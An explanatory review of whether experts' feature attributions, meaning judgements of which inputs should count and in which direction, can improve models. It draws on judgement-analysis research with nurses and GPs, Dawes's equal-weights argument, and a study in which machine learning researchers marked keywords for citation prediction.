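# Whether human experts can supply feature attributions accurate enough to improve a model, and how to measure that accuracy

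## What a feature attribution is and what makes an expert's attribution accurate

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one per input, that divides the credit for a model's prediction among its inputs. These inputs, called features, might be the words of a review, the regions of an X-ray, the mutations in a tumour, or the columns in a table of loan applicants. Researchers developed attribution methods mainly to explain models to people, but people can also use attributions to teach models. A doctor can tell a learning system which symptoms ought to count, and the training procedure can then push the model towards those symptoms. Such statements are called attribution feedback, and they supplement the usual labels (the correct answers for the training examples).

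Expert attributions might improve a model because experts may know things the training data do not contain. A model may learn a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting where people will use the model. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the word "puppy", which may be more common in online comments labelled as joyful, although a comment about a puppy can just as well be angry or sad. A psychologist could point out that the model should not rely on the word. This helps only if experts are right often enough, and "right" needs a careful definition here.

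### Scores for one prediction and weights for a whole dataset

If a model computes f = 2a + 0.5b, its output for a case with a = 1 and b = 2 is 3. Dividing that 3 between the features requires a baseline, a set of values to compare the case with. If the baseline is zero for both features, moving a from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the output and moving b from 0 to 2 adds 1, so the attributions are 2 and 1. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, state that in any linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value.

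The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an average case with a = 1 and b = 1, the same model's prediction for the same case gives attributions of 0 and 0.5. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

When a model is not a simple sum, the scores also depend on the attribution method. Suppose f = a × b, again with a = 1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero. Occlusion resets one feature at a time to its baseline and records the drop in output. Each feature gets 2, so the scores add up to 4 although the output is only 2. The Shapley value, from game theory, starts with all features at baseline, switches them on one at a time, records how much each adds to the output, and averages over all possible orders. Each feature gets 1, so the scores add up to the output.

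These scores apply to a single prediction, while the weights 2 and 0.5 apply to the whole model, so the two can rank the features differently. With a = 1 and b = 8, the attributions are 2 and 4, so b matters more for this case even though a has the larger weight. Similarly, a doctor who calls blood pressure the decisive factor for one patient but a minor factor in general is not necessarily contradicting herself. Anyone who scores her answers has to know whether she was answering about one patient or about patients in general.

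### The model, the expert and the world

A statement such as "waist size matters for this patient" can be about the model, about the person who makes it, or about patients.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that a feature's attribution can depend on whether it describes the model or the data. They used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed Shapley values for all five features under two definitions. The "interventional" definition breaks the statistical ties between features before measuring each one's effect, and it gave BMI a score of zero. The "observational" definition measures how much learning a feature's value shifts the expected prediction. It gave BMI some of the credit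 because BMI correlates with features the model uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives a simpler example of the same effect. The function f(X1, X2) = X1 does not depend on X2, but X2 receives a non-zero score under the observational definition whenever the two are correlated.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. Interventional scores worked better for loan applicants who want to lower the risk that a bank's model assigns to them. Resetting the top-ranked features to their averages reduced the predicted risk faster when the ranking came from interventional scores. Observational scores worked better for biological discovery. The researchers took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, constructed an artificial drug response from 40 randomly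 chosen genes out of 1,000, and trained a model to predict that response. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

An expert's attribution can be accurate about which features predict the outcome but wrong about her own reasoning, or the other way around. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists several purposes of human explanations, including teaching, assigning blame, and justifying a decision to others. A passage that an expert highlights to justify a label may be a good argument for the label without being what led her to it. A doctor may correctly report that she relies on a certain symptom, even though the symptom predicts nothing. Another doctor may list the right risk factors but in practice go by the patient's age.

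The same ambiguity arises in work on explaining models, where researchers often grade a model's explanation by its resemblance to human highlights. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of models that work on graphs, argues against calling that resemblance "accuracy" because it may capture only the humans' reasoning. *QUACKIE* (2020), a language benchmark, is based on a similar point, that comparing an explanation with human judgement measures its plausibility and does not guarantee that it matches the model's behaviour.

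Attributions used to train a model should be judged against the world, because the aim is better predictions on new cases. But they can describe either what predicts an outcome or what causes it. A prescription can predict a disease very well without causing it, and Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support causal readings only under assumptions that studies rarely state. A physician who thinks in causes would mark the prescription as irrelevant. Following her advice would probably make the model less accurate in the hospital that supplied its training data, but might make it more accurate in a hospital with other prescribing habits. Such a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift.

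### Correlated features and the missing right answer

Suppose that features a and b are equal in every training example, and that the outcome is always twice their shared value. Models with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1) then make identical predictions on every example, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when a and b differ. At a = 1 and b = 0, for example, the first model predicts 2 and the second predicts 1.

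Which of them training produces depends on the penalty the modeller uses. A penalty on squared weights favours (1, 1), whose squares sum to 2, over (2, 0), whose squares sum to 4. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for both. Chen and colleagues note that Lasso, the standard method with the absolute penalty, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group, while Elastic Net, which combines the two penalties, spreads the credit across the group.

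Real features are seldom identical, but correlated features cause a weaker form of the same problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when equally good models rank a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (free of ties). A ranking that matches each model must change between models, and one that stays fixed is wrong about one of them. The only other option is to declare a tie. The researchers also checked the proof by computer. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend retraining the model many times and averaging the attributions, which gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores.

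If an expert is graded against an answer key from a single trained model, part of the grade depends on chance. An expert may also have good grounds for an answer that the data cannot confirm. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that if one feature fully determines another, one might want to give the first all the credit and the second none. An expert who knows that a drives b would therefore answer (2, 0) for a and b. Her advice is most valuable in this situation, because the data cannot supply the answer, but it is also hardest to check.

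### The forms that feedback takes

Studies collect attribution feedback in many forms, and the forms make quite different demands on the expert.

| Form | What the expert supplies | What it asks of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance feedback | Whether a feature matters | Knowledge that some effect exists, without its sign or size |
| Directional feedback | Whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted value | The sign, which may depend on other features |
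| Rank | An order of importance | Comparisons between features in different units |
| Exact score | A number for each feature | A baseline, a scale and a view of how features combine |
| Mask | A map over one input that marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant | A decision about every region, including those left blank |
| Rationale | Highlighted words or passages that support a label | A sense of how much evidence is enough |
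| Gaze | A recording of where the expert looked | Only the ordinary task; researchers must infer relevance from looking |
| Groups of features | Which features form one meaningful unit | Knowledge of the parts, such as organs, and not of their influence |

The more demanding forms of attribution give more information. In the linear example, an expert who correctly attributes 2 to a (at a = 1, with a baseline of zero) fixes its weight at 2, while an expert who says only that a matters rules out only a weight of zero. But errors also carry over to the weight, so an expert who mistakenly says 3 pushes it to 3.

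People may also be worse at giving the more demanding forms of attribution. *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning* (Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini, 2021) cites psychological research suggesting that people find it more natural to identify which features have a causal effect than to estimate how strong it is. If that holds for experts, it favours relevance feedback, even though each answer gives the model less information.

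### Turning experts' criteria into a score

Experts can often say what makes a good group of pixels, even though nobody can sensibly put a number on each of the thousands of pixels in an image. Jin and colleagues worked with domain experts to turn such criteria into scores in the FIX benchmark, which covers six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine. A program proposes groups of features for an input, and a task-specific function scores each group between 0 and 1. Each feature then receives the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does, and the final score is the mean over all features.

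For images of gallbladder surgery, the scoring function uses surgeons' outlines of organs. It calculates a group's overlap with each outline by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. The group's rating is its highest overlap with any one outline. If an outline has 100 pixels and the group contains 80 of them plus 20 others, their overlap is 80/120, or about 0.67.

The cosmology maps, which show how matter is spread through space, come without outlines, so the criterion itself does the work. Cosmologists look for voids, which are emptier than average, and clusters, which are very dense. The function counts a pixel as void if its intensity is below zero and as cluster if it is more than three standard deviations above zero. A group's rating is the share of its pixels that are either, multiplied by a purity term that is highest when they are all of one kind. (Jin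 and colleagues describe the purity of an even mixture as 0, but their printed formula gives 0.5.)

The baseline results give some reason to doubt that these scores capture what experts want. On the surgery images, treating the whole picture as a single group scored 0.46, while the best real segmentation method scored 0.36. No surgeon would call the whole picture a useful feature, but it scores well under the formula because it leaves no pixel without a rating and overlaps with a large organ simply by covering everything. On the cosmology maps, random groups scored 0.551 and the best method scored 0.559. For the chest X-rays, the anatomical "expert" outlines came from a pre-trained model because the researchers could not find a dataset with both outlines and diagnoses. Jin and colleagues left for later the test that matters most for training, which is whether a model does better when it learns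 from expert-aligned features.

A successor, *T-FIX* by Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to written explanations by language models. Its criteria are sentences, for example that being over 65 makes sepsis progress faster. A language model drafted the criteria and experts left about 90% of them unchanged, which may mean that they agreed or just that accepting a draft is easy. Users can replace criteria where experts disagree. Across six language models and seven tasks, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent association between how well explanations met the experts' criteria and how often the answers were correct, which is a reason not to use alignment with experts as a measure of correctness.

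### Four ways to check an expert

Most researchers who ask experts for knowledge do not check it. In 28 papers from 1995 to 2020, Kerrigan and colleagues identified 73 "elicitation paths", which are distinct combinations of what the researchers asked for, how they asked and what they did with the answer. The researchers validated the answers in 18 of the 73 paths (25%), and Kerrigan and colleagues counted even a majority vote among experts as validation. In 17 paths (23%), the method accounted for unreliable answers. Researchers asked which features matter in ten paths, for weights in one and for direction in one. The sample is not exhaustive and predates most recent work, but Kerrigan and colleagues also found little research on how well any given way of asking works.

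The easiest check is expert agreement, which is how closely two experts, or one expert on two occasions, mark the same features. Low agreement is a warning, since an expert who marks different features each week cannot be giving the model stable guidance. It does not prove error, because when features a and b are interchangeable, one expert may reasonably mark a and the other b. High agreement does not prove accuracy either, because experts may have learned the same mistake in training, and some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each mark 80% of the words at random will agree on whether to mark about 68% of the words, so careful studies correct for chance.

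Reference accuracy compares the expert's attributions with an outside standard, such as a known data-generating rule or weights estimated from a large sample. It comes closest to the everyday meaning of "accurate", but the standard is hard to find. Chen and colleagues knew their 40 genes because they had picked them at random, so no biologist could have named them. Such a reference can test a method but not an expert. Weights estimated from real data can test experts, subject to the caveats above about correlated features.

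A third check tests a model on the marked features alone. If a classifier can still predict the label from the highlighted words, they contain enough evidence for that classifier, a property called sufficiency. The reverse test, for comprehensiveness, deletes the highlights to see whether the prediction gets worse. Carton and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, examined six datasets and found that human highlights do not necessarily score well on either measure, and that results vary greatly between models and classes. It is therefore hard to tell from a poor score whether the expert is at fault. A text with most of its words removed looks unlike anything the model has learned from, and deleting one feature changes little if another carries the same information. Sarpong and Commey describe a partial remedy from work on model explanations, which is to retrain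 the model on the reduced inputs and compare the result with that of deleting features at random.

Downstream gain is how much better a model trained with attribution feedback performs on held-out data than the same model trained without it. It directly measures what the feedback is meant to achieve. But a gain does not show that the experts were right, because the extra training signal may help whatever its content, for example by keeping the model from fitting noise. A random-feedback control, which replaces the experts' attributions with random ones, can detect this. Nor does the lack of a gain show that the experts were wrong. The training method may have failed to make use of accurate attributions, or the model may already have learned the same thing from the labels. The test data may also resemble the training data too closely. If a and b are still correlated in the test set, an expert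 who correctly rejected b will appear to have contributed nothing.

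## How well the weights of doctors, nurses and other judges match the evidence

Psychologists have compared experts' weights with outside standards for about a century. In 1917, Hughes asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn and worked out an equation that reproduced their ratings. Armstrong (2001) reports in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* that the experts largely agreed with one another, but the equation's results correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The equation showed that the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear.

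### Three sets of weights

Hughes's approach is now called judgement analysis, or policy capturing. An expert judges a series of cases that all have the same features, which this literature calls cues. The researcher then regresses the judgements on the cues to find the weights that best reproduce them, known as the expert's inferred weights. These describe the judgements she made and may not reflect how she thought about them. To get her stated weights, the researcher asks her for them, often by having her divide 100 points among the cues. Predictive weights come from a regression of the true outcomes on the same cues.

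Attribution feedback consists of the weights experts state, and its reference accuracy depends on how close those weights are to the predictive ones. Most studies compare stated weights with inferred ones, or inferred weights with predictive ones, so the evidence on how close stated weights are to predictive ones is mostly indirect.

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, puts the two regressions side by side. The cues stand in the middle like a lens, with the true outcome on one side and the judgement on the other. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, give a simplified equation for how well the judgements track the outcomes:

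achievement ≈ G × Re × Rs

Achievement is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes. Re measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. Rs measures how well the weights inferred from the expert's judgements reproduce those judgements, and it drops when she judges similar cases differently from one day to the next. G is the correlation between the predictions from these two sets of weights, so it measures how good her policy is with her inconsistency removed. If G is 0.9 and Re and Rs are both 0.8, achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58.

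### Nurses who look for patients at risk

Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, compared inferred with predictive weights for nurses trying to spot patients about to deteriorate. They drew 25 cases at random from the records of 673 patients and described each by five vital signs. The judges were 34 experienced nurses, with an average of 12 years of practice, and 63 students. The judges assessed the cases first on paper and then with a patient simulator and a bedside monitor. The correct answer was "at risk" if hospital records showed that the patient had gone to intensive care, received resuscitation or died.

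For each nurse, Yang and Thompson correlated every cue with her judgements and turned the correlations into shares of their total:

relative weight of cue i = |ri| / (|r1| + |r2| + … + |r5|)

They did the same with the outcomes in place of the judgements.

| Cue | Nurses' median weight, on paper | Nurses' median weight, with the simulator | Predictive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.320 |
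| Consciousness | 0.245 | 0.236 | 0.301 |
| Heart rate | 0.265 | no significant difference from predictive | 0.248 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| Temperature | 0.149 | 0.158 | 0.052 |

The nurses gave temperature almost three times its predictive weight and gave too little to breathing and consciousness. Still, their median weights on paper broadly matched the predictive weights, with a correlation of 0.88 across the five cues. Their main fault was spreading the weight too evenly. The three strongest cues hold 87% of the predictive weight but only about 80% of a typical nurse's. On paper, the experienced nurses came closer than the students on consciousness but fell further short on respiration rate.

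The answer key also has weaknesses. Yang and Thompson do not state whether they calculated the predictive weights from the 25 scenarios or from all 673 patients. If they used only the 25 scenarios, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.2, and some of the nurses' apparent errors could be errors in the key. A simple correlation also understates the importance of temperature if both very high and very low readings indicate danger. Because the formula uses absolute values, a nurse who interpreted a cue in the wrong direction would get the same weight as one who interpreted it correctly.

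Medians also hide how far individuals differ. Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, sent 28 Irish general practitioners 34 versions of the same fictional patient with back pain. A weighted sum of five cues typically accounted for about 80% of the variation in a doctor's severity ratings. But one doctor put 98% of the weight on the patient's current pain and another put 3% on it. The study did not assess accuracy, since nobody knows the correct weights for such cases, but 98% and 3% can hardly both be close to correct.

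### What experts say they do and what they do

Inferred weights are of little use for attribution feedback if experts cannot state them. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) reviews earlier work on whether people can do this and reports new experiments with GPs. The psychologists Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded in 1971 that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate that of the few major ones. In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, 98% of the students who assessed nations on four cues reported using all four, but regressions showed that only 26% had.

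Reilly and Doherty tested students on job offers in 1989 and on potential room-mates in 1992. The correlations Harries reports between the students' stated and inferred weights vary much more than the doctors' correlations.

| Study | Judges and task | Cues | Average correlation of stated with inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and Doherty, 1989 | 40 students, job offers | 19 | 0.20 before the task, 0.44 after it |
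| Reilly and Doherty, 1992 | 77 students in four groups, room-mates | 6 or 12 | 0.43 to 0.92 |
| Harries | 33 GPs, cholesterol-lowering drugs | 13 | 0.66 |
| Harries | 34 GPs, preventive drugs for migraine | 13 | 0.69 |
| Harries | 12 GPs, hormone replacement therapy | 13 | 0.67 |
| Harries | 36 GPs, risk of heart disease | 12 | 0.68 |

(The 0.92 is doubtful. Harries gives it once as an ordinary correlation and once on a transformed scale, where it would correspond to about 0.73.)

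The doctors tended to overrate cues rather than underrate them. Cues that a doctor rated low had little influence on her decisions, but those she rated high sometimes had a strong influence and sometimes had none. On average, about four of the twelve or thirteen cues influenced a doctor, and she rated more than that as important. Most of the doctors overrated the same cues, which suggests a shared belief rather than a quirk of individual memory.

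Studies disagree on whether judges' stated weights reproduce their judgements better than equal weights do. Kirwan and colleagues found in 1986 that stated weights did worse than equal weights for 49 of 89 physicians who assessed rheumatoid arthritis. Three other teams that Harries cites found that stated weights did better. Weights inferred from a person's judgements reliably do better than either. In a study of university salaries, Doherty and a colleague used stated and inferred weights to predict judgements they had held back, and the inferred weights were more accurate for all 40 judges.

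Reilly and Doherty also found that many students could recognise their own weights, which seems to contradict the findings above. They invited the 40 students from the job study back and showed the 11 who came the inferred weights of all 40. Seven picked out their own, when each had a one in 40 chance of guessing correctly. Doherty and colleagues compare this to the way people can recognise their own face in a photograph but cannot describe it well in words and numbers.

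Harries repeated the test with doctors about ten months after their original decisions. Each doctor saw twelve bar charts and could choose three, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. For cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 doctors found the chart of their inferred weights and 18 of 30 found the chart of the weights they had stated. For migraine, 12 of 30 found each chart. The doctors who recognised their inferred weights had not been significantly more accurate than the others when stating them. Recognition may therefore require very little self-knowledge. A doctor who looks for the chart closest to what she believes she does will often choose the one showing her inferred weights, because they partly overlap with her stated weights.

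### Do people have access to their reasons?

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson offered a general explanation for such results, arguing that people cannot observe what causes their judgements. In their studies, participants overlooked factors that had influenced them and cited others that had not. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements using "a priori, implicit causal theories" about what would plausibly produce them, much as an outside observer would.

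Critics replied that an inaccurate report does not prove a lack of knowledge. In a 1988 review of the debate, White pointed out that someone can know a computer program without knowing which outputs went with which inputs, and vice versa. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose cholesterol is above 7 unless they are over 70. She may know this rule and still not know how much age influenced her decisions over 100 patients, which is what a regression weight measures. People are also bad at judging correlations. Harries cites findings that they do not notice correlations of 0.2 or 0.4 in unfamiliar data, and call correlations of 0.6 small.

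Ericsson and Simon also replied that people who think aloud can accurately report what they are attending to, but not steps that have become automatic. This is only partly reassuring about experts, because practice makes steps automatic.

Harries could check some of the replies. If doctors know the order of importance and only struggle with numbers, comparing ranks should give much better agreement. Ranks gave 0.59 for cholesterol drugs and 0.64 for migraine, slightly worse than comparing the numbers themselves. Harries also rejected the possibility that the doctors were following more complicated rules, which the linear equations had misdescribed.

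The evidence for shared theories is stronger. The doctors' stated weights for heart risk implied much more similar judgements than their inferred weights did (0.82 against 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) also describes an experiment in which 30 GPs had to select the information they wanted before each decision. Their stated weights resembled the pattern of what they looked at rather than what they used.

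A doctor who repeats the textbook may give better weights for training a model than one who describes how she actually makes decisions, as long as the textbook is right.

### Why the wrong sizes may not matter

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that a linear model can do well even if nobody gets the sizes of the weights right. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit a large set of outcomes. The philosophers Bishop and Trout give the example of a formula that predicts the price of mature Bordeaux from the wine's age and the weather of its vintage. An improper linear model gets its weights in some other way, such as by making them all equal. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already argued that even random weights outdo human judges, as long as someone has first coded every cue in a consistent direction. On this view, the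 expert's contribution is to choose the cues and say whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

A small example shows why equal weights can work. Suppose two uncorrelated cues, x1 and x2, each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best score is 0.6x1 + 0.3x2, but an expert with no view on the sizes of the weights uses x1 + x2. The covariance of the two scores is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and their standard deviations are √(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.67 and √2 = 1.41. Dividing 0.9 by the product of 0.67 and 1.41 gives a correlation of 0.95. The expert's score is therefore close to the best one, even though it misjudges the relative importance of the cues by a factor of two.

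Now suppose she thinks the weaker cue points the other way and uses x1 − x2. The standard deviations stay the same, but the covariance falls to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the correlation with the best score falls to 0.32. Leaving the cue out would have been far better, because x1 alone correlates 0.89 with the best score. If she instead gets both signs right but adds a third, useless cue with the same weight, the correlation is 0.77.

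Correlation between the cues widens the gap between the effects of getting a weight's size wrong and getting its sign wrong. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5, the equal-weight score correlates 0.98 with the best score, and the score with the flipped sign correlates 0.19.

A high G in the lens model, which Doherty and colleagues describe as typical, is weak evidence that an expert's weights are accurate. In the example, the expert who used x1 + x2 has a G of 0.95 despite her error.

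Results on real data mostly agree with Dawes. In 1974 he and Corrigan reanalysed data from four studies and found that equal weights predicted better than weights inferred from judges. Simester and Brodie modelled how 38 judges in New Zealand sentenced sex offenders, using 23 features of the offenders and their offences. Their model was about as accurate as equal weights, though they tested it on only 22 cases. Armstrong concludes that the modeller needs the right variables and the right directions, but only roughly the right sizes. He advises discarding any variable whose estimated sign contradicts the expert's belief, which puts a good deal of trust in experts' signs.

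### Replacing experts with models of themselves

If inconsistency reduces experts' accuracy more than bad weights do, an equation that uses the weights inferred from an expert's judgments should predict better than the expert, because it applies those weights the same way every time. In the lens model, the equation's expected correlation with the outcome is G × Re. In the earlier example, this is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the expert.

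*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) collected 35 studies with 52 tasks, 532 experts and 578 novices, and calculated this gain for each task. The equation did better than the people in 42 tasks. The average gain was 0.07 overall, 0.12 over novices and only 0.03 over experts, where the confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.10.

| Field | Tasks | Gain over all judges | Gain over experts only |
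|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Other | 13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The fields look different mainly because studies in some fields tested more novices. One study with eight students produced gains of 0.73 and 0.67 on two tasks, which accounts for much of the figure for psychology. Among experts, the equation and the person perform about equally well in every field. These estimates are not very stable, however. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems, the overall gain rose to 0.23, and the gain in medicine rose from 0.01 to 0.35.

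A gain of zero is still a respectable result, because it means that the weights predict as well as a trained professional who looks at each case. But it can also mean that the professional knows something the weights leave out. The full lens model equation has a second term for this, C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²), where C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums fail to explain. In the example, a C of 0.3 would add 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.11 to the expert's achievement and shrink the gain from 0.14 to about 0.04. In one of the older studies, clinicians who estimated IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests beat the equations by 0.14 and 0.17, and asking them only for weights would have lost whatever knowledge gave them that advantage.

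The meta-analysis supports only part of Dawes's case. It compares people's judgments with predictions based on weights inferred from those judgments, but it doesn't test equal weights or the weights people say they use.

### Choice, sign and size

Harries compared doctors' stated weights with predictive ones. The 36 GPs in the heart-risk task rated 100 hypothetical patients, and a computer program based on a long-running study of heart disease in Framingham calculated each patient's risk of a coronary event over ten years. The average correlation with the program's weights was −0.09 for both the doctors' stated weights and their inferred weights. The program is a poor standard because it used only six of the twelve cues. It ignored family history and existing arterial disease, for example, which doctors have good reason to count. But the correlation is still too low to support much confidence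 in the sizes of the weights that doctors state, and the wide disagreement among the Irish GPs is another reason for doubt.

Experts are better at choosing cues than at weighting them, but they tend to include too many. The nurses gave considerable weight to temperature, and the GPs rated some cues as important that hardly affected their own decisions. Armstrong describes a study in which psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with the patients' suspiciousness, but actual assaults correlated −0.03 with it. One such cue makes a score only a little worse, but the effect of several adds up. If only four of 13 uncorrelated cues matter, and matter equally, a score that weights all 13 equally has a correlation of just 0.55 with the best score. Equal weights can therefore safely replace the experts' weights only after somebody has removed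 the irrelevant cues. The GPs' low ratings may be more useful for this than their high ones, although Harries checked the ratings against the doctors' decisions, not against patients' outcomes.

Dawes's argument relies most on the signs of the weights, which researchers have tested least, partly because relative weights like those of Yang and Thompson discard them. In Harries's heart-risk task, all 36 doctors said that smoking, diabetes, high cholesterol and a family history of heart disease raise the risk, and 35 said so of high blood pressure. Age was the strongest predictor in the program, with older patients at far greater risk, but only 11 doctors said that risk rises with age. Eight said that age makes no difference, and 17 said that younger patients are at greater risk.

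It is unlikely that half of these doctors didn't know that heart attacks are more common in old age. Harries suggests that some were thinking of lifetime risk, or thought that an old patient with the same symptoms had already proved to be a survivor. Others may have carried over their answers from the previous task, which asked whom they would treat. The doctors were asked to judge "risk" without a time limit, while the program calculated it over ten years. Cancer researchers have collected directional feedback from experts on mutations that predict drug response. Anyone who collects such feedback has to specify the outcome and the period before a wrong sign can count as the expert's mistake.

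## Machine learning researchers marking words that predict citations

In Dawes's argument, experts only have to choose the cues and give each one a direction. Micallef, Sundin and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions*, asked machine learning researchers for almost exactly this and fed the answers into a model that predicted a scientific document's relative citation count in the field of artificial intelligence (AI) from its keywords. Half of the 162 documents went into a test set, which left 81 for estimating 457 weights, one for each keyword. Many different sets of weights would therefore fit the training data equally well.

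The 23 participants were PhD students and postdocs with at least two years of research experience in machine learning. In each of 20 rounds, they saw ten words and clicked to say whether each word makes AI papers more likely to cite the document. The session took about half an hour, or at most nine seconds per word.

Micallef and colleagues call a word "relevant" if the answer is yes, but a yes means that the word raises the prediction, so the feedback is directional. Participants could not say that a word lowers the prediction. A "no" covered both words with no effect and words that point to another field, such as "sql".

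### From a mark to a weight

The model predicts with a weighted sum of the keywords. It is Bayesian, so each weight starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the model sees any data. A "relevant" mark changes the prior:

without a mark: w ~ N(0, s²)

with a mark: w ~ half-N(0, a × s²)

The first line is a normal distribution centred on zero, so positive and negative weights are equally plausible. The second is a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve, so weights can't be negative. The model estimates the multiplier a from the data, starting from an expected value of 6. When a = 6, the curve is √6, or about 2.4, times as wide, and the expected weight rises from 0 to about 2s.

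If someone wrongly marks a word that has no effect, the data can still pull its weight back towards zero. But no amount of data can make a marked word's weight negative, even if the word lowers the citation count. Micallef and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be sensitive to such errors.

Answering "no" for a word has the same effect on its prior as not being asked about it. The word's prior variance falls only when other words are marked relevant, because the prior sets a limited share of the variation for all the words together to explain (about 10%) and divides that share among them. If a participant marks 100 of the 457 words as relevant and a is 6, the prior variance of every other word's weight falls by about half.

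The model also treats each mark separately, so marking both "neural" and "network" gives two boosts, even if the words nearly always occur together. *Human-in-the-loop Active Covariance Learning for Improving Prediction in Small Data Sets* (2019) notes that most methods of this kind make the same independence assumption, which keeps the questions easy but ignores what experts know about how features depend on each other.

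### Choosing the next ten words

Participants could answer for only 200 of the 457 words, so the choice of words mattered. Twelve participants received words in random order, and a second program, called the user model, chose the words for the other eleven.

The user model describes each word with 20 numbers, each measuring how typical the word is of one cluster of documents. The clusters come from more than 8,000 documents and were built without citation counts. A linear regression then uses the participant's marks so far to estimate how likely she is to call each remaining word relevant. If she marks "classification" as relevant, words from similar documents get higher estimates.

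The program adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and shows the ten words with the highest totals. A word with an estimate of 0.7 and a bonus of 0.05 ranks below a word with an estimate of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.3, because an answer about the second word would give the program more information. The first round has no marks yet, so the program starts from the weights the prediction model learned from the training data.

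### What the marks achieved

Without any marks, the model's mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and truth) on the test documents was 0.93. After 200 answers, the error averaged 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the 23 participants, all of whom improved the model. The share of variation explained rose from about 7% to 16%.

Guided selection also beat random selection (p = 0.026). The test compared the largest gap between the two groups' average error curves with the gaps that arise when people are randomly shuffled between the groups. The result is therefore evidence that guidance speeds up learning, but it does not show that guidance leads to a better model after 200 answers.

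The p-value for the overall improvement, 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, is about the smallest the test can produce with 23 people, so it reflects only that everyone improved the model. All of them worked with the same 81 training documents and the same 81 test documents. Other researchers would probably help with these documents too, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that marks would help with a different set.

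Micallef and colleagues did not measure how often the marks were right, although the larger citation data set from which they took the documents might have supplied a reference for checking them. Participants' comments give some reason to expect disagreement. Several were unsure how to treat words like "distribution" and "cluster", which have one meaning in AI and another elsewhere. One participant found it hard to decide whether a word had to be exclusive to AI, in which case almost no word would have qualified.

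The experiment also had no random-feedback control. The group that saw words in random order still gave real answers, so it cannot serve as one. Random marks would probably have made the predictions worse, since many would have forced a weight to have the wrong sign. But they could also have helped a little, because positive weights on any large set of words make the prediction rise with the number of keywords in a document, and documents with many keywords may attract more citations. Without the control, it is unclear how much of the 0.09 improvement came from the researchers' knowledge.

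### Counting the same data twice

The participants may also have been repeating the training data. Below the ten words, the screen showed a heatmap of the average relative citation count, in each of ten fields, of training documents containing each word. The instructions told participants to use it, while warning that it covered only 81 documents. In a questionnaire afterwards, 91.7% of those who saw randomly chosen words said they had consulted it, as did 75% of those with guided selection. (The percentages for the guided group are all twelfths, although the analysis included only eleven of its members.)

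Some participants consulted the heatmap only for unfamiliar words, and a few ignored it. One checked every answer against it and wrote, "if not, I reconsidered and might change my answer". Another marked general terms as relevant whenever the heatmap showed a high value.

Suppose the training data imply a 0.8 probability that a word is relevant, or odds of 4 to 1. A participant who knows nothing about the word sees this estimate and answers 0.8. If the model treats her answer as independent evidence, it multiplies the two odds to get 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The model becomes more confident even though her answer added no information. If the pattern was a coincidence in 81 documents, the model now relies on it more heavily.

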